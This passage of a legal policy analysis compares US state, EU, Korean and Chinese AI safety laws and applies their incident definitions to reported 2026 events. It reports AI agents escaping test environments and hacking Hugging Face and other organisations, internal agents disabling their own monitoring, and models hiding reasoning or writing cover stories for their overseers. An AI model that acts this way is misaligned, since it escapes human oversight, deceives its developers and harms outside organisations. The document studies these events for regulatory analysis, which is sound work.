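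Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring a company under the law, and the duties would then cover all of the company's risky activities. The American frontier laws partly do this, since large developers must also assess the risks of internal use. However, the transparency reports they require cover only frontier models. If a large developer in Illinois released a smaller model that was better at hacking than its frontier model, the frontier law would not require a transparency report on it. Under the entity-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, the company would have to disclose major new capabilities in any of its models at regular intervals.

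## Which harms count, tested on the incidents of 2026

A law can cover a model without covering the harm it does. California's frontier law was in force when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in arguably fits one part of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" and doesn't fit the others, because no one was reported hurt.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

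The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
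- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something in the same way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

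The listed routes and the "single incident" condition exclude many harms. If a chatbot gave 100 people dangerous medical advice and all of them became seriously ill, this would probably not count, because medical advice is not a listed route and each illness might be a separate incident. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harms that include dangerous medical advice (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

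A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

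A single injury is enough for the first and third events. Only the fourth can happen before anyone is harmed, so only the fourth can serve as a warning. The theft of a model's weights would not be a critical safety incident if the thief had not yet used them.

### Systemic risks and serious incidents in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four named systemic risks:

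- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and includes making them easier through automated discovery of software flaws;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

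Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four specified risks, but the Code does not give those threats the same status.

These are risks to assess in advance. The AI Act separately defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's reporting rules also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which matters a great deal for the events of 2026.

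| Law and term | What it protects | How large the harm must be | How the AI must be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois: catastrophic risk | Life, health, property | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Three listed routes |
| The same laws: critical safety incident | Life and health, and the developer's control of the model | One injury can be enough; none for deception | Four listed events |
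| EU: systemic risk | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society | Significant and able to spread at scale | Through high-impact capabilities |
| EU: serious incident | Life, health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | "Serious", except for breaches of rights | Directly or indirectly |
| Korea: safety duties | Life, physical safety, fundamental rights | Broad and significant | Any route |
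| China: tests for public AI services | State security, "core socialist values", personal and commercial rights, reliable answers | No measure of harm; pass rates for answers | Through what the service generates |

The Korean Act does not define the "AI safety accidents" that operators must monitor. China's binding rules on AI services have no incident category for models that break out of test environments.

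### Which laws were in force

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's was in force during the 2026 incidents. In the EU, model developers' duties were in force, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in.

Korea's Act was also in force, and it might apply if the agents had reached Koreans' personal data, since privacy is a fundamental right. China's rules on public AI services would not apply, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots to the public in mainland China.

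No court or regulator has ruled on whether any of the incidents met these definitions, so the answers depend on the legal texts and public accounts of what happened. California's definitions apply only if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and neither company has published how many operations it used to train the models involved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hundreds of agents that were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes both the attack and OpenAI's statement.

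| Clause | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: tampering with or theft of weights, causing injury | No | No reported injury |
| California: catastrophic risk that materialised | No | Two routes fit (cyberattack and evading control), but there were no reported casualties or damage near $1 billion |
| California: loss of control causing injury | No | OpenAI lost control, but no one was reported hurt |
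| California: deception of the developer | Arguable | Depends on whether the agents hid their actions, and on the risk this showed |
| EU Act: death or serious harm to health | No | None reported |
| EU Act: disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | The disruption would have to be irreversible |
| EU Act: breach of fundamental rights obligations | Possible | Depends on whether the agents reached the personal data of people in the EU |
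| EU Act: serious harm to property | Possible | Depends on whether damage to servers and data counts, and how bad it was |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | The model carried out a cyberattack |

In California's law, only the deception clause could plausibly apply. Breaking out of a test environment defeats a control, but it is not necessarily deceptive. If the agents also concealed their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, the first part of the clause is met. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether the agents would deceive their developer.

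The remaining question is whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating against an outside company is strong evidence that it did. OpenAI could reply that the agents did not intend serious damage, and the independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This reply is not very persuasive, because agents willing to attack a company for such a minor reason might do the same to a hospital.

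A later disclosure fits the clause better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because this happened during internal use, the exception for tests is less likely to apply.

### Claude models in real systems

At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) counted four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet.

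These incidents are further from California's definitions than the Hugging Face attack. They fit the cyberattack route, assuming that no one was meaningfully supervising the models, but there were again no reported injuries or very large losses. It is less clear that the models evaded Anthropic's control, because they were doing the kind of task they had been given, but against the wrong targets. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not attempted to conceal anything. If that is right, the deception clause does not apply.

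In the EU, the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incidents much better. Whether the Act's own definition applies depends on what the models damaged or read, and on whether any of the organisations had operations in the EU.

Whether an incident counts also depends on which interests the law protects. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, mentions an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. A similar intrusion into a database in the EU could count as a serious incident, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. Under California's frontier law, it would count only if the model also deceived its developer or someone was hurt, because loss of privacy is not a listed harm.

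The same complaint describes an AI model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The deception clause does not cover this incident because it applies only to deception of the developer.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to a review described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

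Finding the flaws was not an incident under any of these laws, because it caused no harm. But the ability to find them might still count as a risk that a developer must assess.

Automated discovery of software flaws clearly counts in the EU. The Code names it as part of cyber offence, whether the user is a criminal or a security engineer.

California's definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction but not with hacking. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang chose a hospital as its target, used a model to find a flaw in the hospital's network and directed each step of the attack. Even if more than 50 patients died, the attack might not count under the cyberattack provision because the gang supervised the model. A prosecutor could argue that "meaningful human oversight" means oversight by someone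 responsible, but the definition does not say so.

The exclusion for public information would not help the developer, because newly discovered flaws are not public. An agent that found and used flaws without human direction would qualify under the cyberattack route. A developer of a model like Mythos therefore has to consider catastrophic risk from autonomous attacks, but the more familiar danger of criminals using the model as a tool may fall outside the definition.

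Korea's test has no such gap, because it does not list routes to harm. A model that could help attack power stations or hospitals would probably meet the test. But a developer will find it much harder to tell in advance whether a less capable model meets it.

### What the European Commission has asked

Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The August information requests went to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). They were general requests, not accusations against each company.

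The Commission's tone then sharpened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also mentioned recalling models as an option in extreme cases. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether developers can still monitor their models, and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission's page about the panel.

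According to Euronews, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacks after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

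According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if the answers are inadequate or the Scientific Panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the next step is to evaluate the model, possibly including its source code.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all, rather than how it defines a serious incident. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers the incidents and that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions and reports that the Commission likens the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

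OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required one. The filing does not settle whether it did, since a company may report an event out of caution.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that route, it may not need to prove that a serious incident occurred, because assessing systemic risks is a separate duty.

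### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

The front page of the complaint cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. A public nuisance is roughly a harmful condition affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people. California courts have upheld a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes, so there is precedent for treating a dangerous business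 practice as a nuisance, but using nuisance law against AI testing is new.

The state makes two main allegations:

- OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.
- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

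The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give investigators full details. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

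Both legal grounds avoid the difficulties with SB 53's definitions, because the state does not have to show 50 casualties, a $1 billion loss or a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It can also rely on what OpenAI told the public. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's alleged breach of its own internal policies resembles a breach of SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their published frameworks, and a developer can break that rule without an incident occurring.

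The nonprofits' lawsuit also uses the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny reports that another nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In the United States, general laws have so far been used more than the law written for frontier models.

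### Countable harms and warning signs

The main argument for narrow definitions is that they let a developer tell when it has a duty. A company can count injuries, but it cannot easily decide whether an event is "serious" when regulators in 27 countries and a court might each interpret the word differently. Narrow definitions also keep regulators from having to review too many incidents. The nonprofits' complaint refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Many of these may have been trivial, and an agency that had to read about all of them might miss the important ones.

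The argument is weaker than it looks, because the part of California's definition that matters most in practice can't be applied by counting harms. Whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as hard to judge as whether damage is serious. The countable parts are clear mainly because they apply only after harm has occurred. A developer must report a loss of control that causes one broken arm, but may not have to report hundreds of agents attacking a company for days if no one is hurt.

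The case for covering warning signs is that catastrophes are rare and regulators cannot learn from events that have not happened. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. The Scientific Panel's experts were concerned that many AI incidents may go unreported, and the public knows about the 2026 break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. A wider definition would still leave some incidents unreported, since OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed.

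Much of the disagreement comes from using one definition for both reporting and punishment. A company should be able to predict what it can be fined for, which favours defining harms narrowly. Reporting is a much lighter burden, and California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so reporting a near miss would not automatically make it public. A legislature could therefore require confidential reports whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, and reserve the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds for the heaviest duties and penalties. The EU's Code comes close to this reporting rule by listing cyberattacks among the events that developers must report, but it applies only to developers that have signed it.

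## Models used only inside the company

Many duties in AI law begin when a developer offers a model to someone else, which has not yet happened with the strongest models of late 2026. According to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

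Some gap between internal and public models is normal. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The evaluator METR, which Pistillo cites, estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no current plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

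### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The EU's duties for general-purpose models start when a developer places a model on the market, meaning it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. For AI systems, the Act has a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Models have no such trigger, so a model used only inside the company that developed it seems at first to fall outside these duties.

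Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a developer that uses its own model for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

The word "always" may override the exemption, in which case the strongest models are covered even when only their developer uses them. It may instead mean only that such models get no special treatment once they are on the market. The order of the sentences favours the first reading, but the Act's article on scope favours the second because it mentions only developers that place models on the market.

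Based on the exemption's limits, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that ranks applicants for jobs in the developer's Dublin office would count, but one that summarises meeting notes would not.

AI research falls between these examples. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its next chatbot could argue that the model is not essential, because its engineers could have done the work more slowly without it. This argument weakens as the model does more of the work.

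### Pistillo's argument from systems

Pistillo argues that the Act already covers most internal use. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface before staff can do much with it, so its developer normally builds it into an AI system. The developer puts that system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market, so the model duties would apply even if no customer uses it.

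Each step has support in the text, but the conclusion means the exemption for purely internal processes would cover very little, since nearly every useful internal model runs inside a system. A court would probably hesitate to read the exemption that narrowly. Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

The argument also depends on where people use the system, since a company could keep the model away from its European staff. Pistillo replies that the Act covers AI systems outside the EU if someone uses their output in the EU, for example when staff in Paris use research that an American system produced.

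### The research exemptions

One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It is unclear whether it covers a test that was meant to be sealed but reaches the internet by mistake, as happened in 2026.

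Article 2(6) excludes models and systems specifically built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 separates this from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to scale up production or develop a product falls into a separate category.

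By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. It would not cover a model that helps engineers use their chips more efficiently for the next training run. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and in EU data protection law "scientific research" is a broad term that includes technological development and privately funded work.

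### Duties before a planned release

If a developer does intend to release a model, the European Commission expects the developer to assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run onward.

The Code of Practice follows the same approach. Its signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, according to Pistillo.

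It is less clear how these promises apply to a model that never reaches the market. The AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

The EU's rules may cover more unreleased models than they first appear to, because the Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company releases one version and keeps a stronger one for its staff, both count as a single model that is already on the market. Anthropic's Model 2 could therefore fall under the EU's rules if it shares a pre-training run with a model that Anthropic sells.

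### Internal use under the American frontier laws

In California, New York and Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases it, so its duty to report critical safety incidents covers unreleased models. Large frontier developers must also address catastrophic risk from internal use in their safety frameworks and in the summaries they normally send the state every three months.

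California also requires the framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model extensively in-house. In Illinois, the yearly audit will also cover the commitments about internal use in a developer's framework.

The public will learn little about these models, because companies must publish transparency reports only when they release a model, and the summaries go to the state, which in California keeps them confidential. These laws do not let any of the states forbid internal use because of a worrying summary.

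The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries cover. A model that makes AI research ten times faster does not pose a catastrophic risk under these laws unless it could also cause mass harm in one of the ways they list, such as by escaping its developer's control.

### "Provide" in Korea and "the public" in China

Because Korea's high-impact duties fall on operators that "provide" AI, a laboratory that keeps a model to itself seems to have none.

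It is less clear whether the safety duties in Article 32 cover internal models, because those duties depend on a system's training compute and apply throughout its life cycle. A company that already sells an AI product in Korea is an operator, so on a literal reading it might have the same duties for an unreleased system. The question is mostly theoretical for foreign companies, because internal use abroad would rarely affect the Korean market or Korean users.

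Chinese rules on generative AI do not cover a model that never reaches "the public". China's ethics review for sensitive research applies before release, but an AI research assistant would probably not need that review.

### Six months of internal research

Suppose a California company with $20 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. For six months its researchers use the model to write training code, run experiments and suggest designs for the next model. The company then retires the model without ever selling it. Assume that the three state laws are fully in force and that no released model came from the same pre-training run.

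| Law | Does it apply during the six months? | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, and unlikely if no one in the EU uses the model or its output | Probably nothing |
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes | About two summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of any critical safety incidents |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably not | Nothing |
| China's rules on AI services | No | Nothing |

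Small changes to these facts would change the outcome under EU law. If the company had planned from the start to sell the model in Europe, it should have notified the Commission once it knew training would pass 10^25 operations. If it changed its mind after six months and released the model, it would need to document how it trained and tested it, and could not treat the model it had used internally as a separate one.

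A company could keep a model to itself but sell the model's output, such as designs for new drugs. Mills reports that some people in the industry favour a similar arrangement, in which frontier models would stay inside the top companies and outsiders would get access through products in science, mathematics and business.

The model would then probably count as on the EU market, because it is essential to a product the company provides to others. The US state laws would still not require a transparency report, because no outsider can use the model itself. In Korea, like the bank that builds its own loan-screening AI, the company could argue that it provides only the results of AI. A private sale of drug designs is not a generative AI service for the Chinese public.

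### What the companies do now

Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI say that some models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They say the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

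Two dozen sources are too few to show how widespread these views are among thousands of staff. But Anthropic accepted much of the concern in its reply. A spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

OpenAI now requires approval before its own staff use a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In August, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

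How far the law can hold OpenAI to such a review may depend on where the company describes it. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific legal obligations, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Penalising OpenAI for skipping a step that appears only in a company blog post would be harder, unless the state could show that the post misled people.

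### Should the law cover internal use?

The first reason to cover internal models is the risk of theft. A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights gets the strongest model available, and the theft is just as dangerous if the developer never meant to sell the model.

Models may also be harder to control inside the company than outside it. A customer's chatbot usually has limited permissions, but Pistillo points out that a model doing AI research may need access to computing power, the developer's code and even its safety and oversight mechanisms. OpenAI's internal agents that disabled their own monitoring had this kind of access.

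The concern specific to internal use is automated AI research. If each model helps design and train the next, capabilities could rise faster than people can check them, and a hidden flaw in one model could affect its successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A law that applies only on release would cover only the final product, after the riskiest work was over.

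Pistillo also argues that it would be inconsistent for the EU's rules to cover internal AI systems but not those built on general-purpose models. A company's simple scheduling tool could then fall under the Act while its most capable research agent did not.

Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them. Documenting and assessing each one would slow research, including safety research that uses deliberately flawed models. This is a good reason not to regulate every experiment, but a weak objection to rules for a frontier model that hundreds of staff use every day. California's focus on extensive internal use is a reasonable way to separate the two.

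The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests of frontier agents and harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. They make it hard to maintain another objection for such agents, that product law exists to protect the public and a model used only by its developer has no effect on outsiders. The objection does hold for most internal tools.

The hardest objection to answer is about secrecy. A report detailed enough for a regulator to judge the danger might also reveal how the model works or where its security is weak, and a government office that collects such reports becomes a target for spies. California's confidential summaries reduce that risk, but outsiders can't check whether a developer's assessment was sound or whether the state acted on it.

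## Complying with several definitions at once

A developer that sells its models worldwide can fall under the American, European and Korean definitions at the same time. Where the laws repeat one another, the extra work is mostly staff time. Different deadlines are harder to manage, but a company that meets the shortest one meets them all. Where the rules truly conflict, obeying one breaks another, and the company has to give something up.

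### Three developers

Suppose three developers each offer a general-purpose model to customers in the EU and Korea, and all the laws are fully in force:

- A US company with $5 billion in annual revenue sells access to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- A European laboratory with €20 million in revenue, nearly all from AI services, publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.
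- A Chinese developer with $200 million in revenue, mostly from AI services, publishes the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. It also runs a free public chatbot on the model in China.

| Definition | US company | European laboratory | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model with systemic risk | Presumed | Presumed | Presumed |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | Yes | No | No |
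| Korea: safety duties | Yes, if the model is state-of-the-art and its risks are broad enough | No | No |
| Korea: local representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China: public generative AI service | No | No | Yes, for the chatbot |

The US company has the most to file. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10^25 operations. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. At release, it publishes a transparency report for the three states and a summary of its training data for the EU. From then on, it sends the states a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months. It also files disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, hires an auditor for Illinois, and submits the results of its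 risk management work to Korea's science minister.

The European laboratory has no obligations under the American frontier laws, because its model used less than half of 10^26 operations. In the EU it has almost all the obligations that the US company has, since the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The EU's maximum fine would be $150 million for the US company, or 3% of its annual revenue, and €15 million for the laboratory, or 75% of its annual revenue.

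The laboratory's best hope is to persuade the Commission that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. It can point out that xAI's Grok 4 probably used about twelve times as much compute. If the Commission agrees, the laboratory's only remaining duties are the copyright policy and the training summary. If the laboratory instead adds 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the laboratory also becomes a frontier developer under the American state laws, with the lighter duties.

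A small company can easily overlook Korea's requirement to have a local representative. The threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue is only about $6.6 million, so all three developers exceed it, although two of them have no safety duties in Korea.

The Chinese developer must clear its chatbot with the authorities at home, but those procedures do not cover weights it publishes for people abroad. It would have to check separately whether the export controls China introduced in October 2026 apply. In the EU, it has the same duties as the European laboratory and must also appoint a representative. If it trained its next model with more than 10^26 operations, it would count as a frontier developer under the American state laws. Its own revenue would be too low for the "large" category unless a company with much higher revenue controlled it.

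### One framework for several laws

Most of the US company's extra work is repetition. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including the EU's Code, six state bills and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine call for companies to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. A company can therefore write one framework and map its sections to each law.

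The large developers have partly done this, but they keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has a framework for each, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The separation helps the companies legally because a promise made only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce.

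CSIS reports that in 2025 researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published frameworks with the safety chapter of the EU's Code and found a great deal of alignment. This alignment is less impressive because the same companies helped shape the Code. CSIS also notes that few developers do well when outside groups grade their actual practices.

A shared framework has to cover the longest list of risks, which for the US company is the EU's. The EU list adds large-scale manipulation to the weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks that all the frontier laws share. Some duties still need separate arrangements. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

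The strictest rule can vary with the facts, which complicates the common advice to build to it. CSIS says that developers must generally keep compliance records for a model's lifetime plus five years, while the EU requires ten years. The EU's period is longer for a model that stays in use for three years, but shorter for one that stays in use for seven.

Describing the same model to authorities in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea also creates a legal risk for the US company. If it calls a cyber risk serious in its EU report but plays the risk down in the summary it publishes for the states, a state attorney general could use the difference as evidence of a misleading statement. One team should therefore write or check all the versions.

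### Incident deadlines

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the deadlines in California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the Illinois deadline. CSIS lists that deadline as 15 days, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. The EU's tiers come from the Code of Practice.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Shorter or later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
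| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |
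| Korea | None in the AI Basic Act | |
| China | None specific to AI models | |

The follow-up deadlines in the EU row are from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

Korea and China do have reporting deadlines in their general cybersecurity rules. A Korean service provider that discovers an intrusion into its network has 24 hours to report it. China's 2025 measures on reporting network security incidents give ordinary network operators at most four hours to report more serious incidents. These rules are written for companies whose networks come under attack, so they fit a developer much less well when its own model carries out the attack.

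Suppose the US company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agents have escaped from a test and damaged a German hospital's network, injuring a patient. Assume that every clock starts at that moment:

| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | The three states, if anyone is still in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU, if the disruption of the hospital may be serious and irreversible |
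| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York and Illinois |
| Saturday 6 March | EU, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 16 March | California; EU, for the patient's injury |

California's 15-day deadline gives the company almost no extra time, because it will have reported to two other states and the EU long before then. The main difficulty is that the early reports go out while engineers are still working out what happened. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that a company must report what it knows, record what is missing, and match the level of detail to the severity of the incident. It adds that reasonable suspicion starts the two-day clock, so a company cannot wait for proof.

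Because the laws define incidents differently, the same event can trigger a reporting deadline in the EU but not in California. If nobody had been hurt in the hospital attack, the Code would still have required the company to report it within five days, but the company could have argued that the three states' laws required no report.

An open-weight developer has a different problem, which is learning that an incident has happened. The European laboratory does not run the copies that other people download, so it has no logs of their use. To address this, the Code asks signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and companies that build on the model a clear way to report problems. A small team can do this, though it will mostly find incidents that somebody else has already noticed.

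### Signing all, part or none of the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA. Signatories join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently, so they have some influence over how the Office interprets it.

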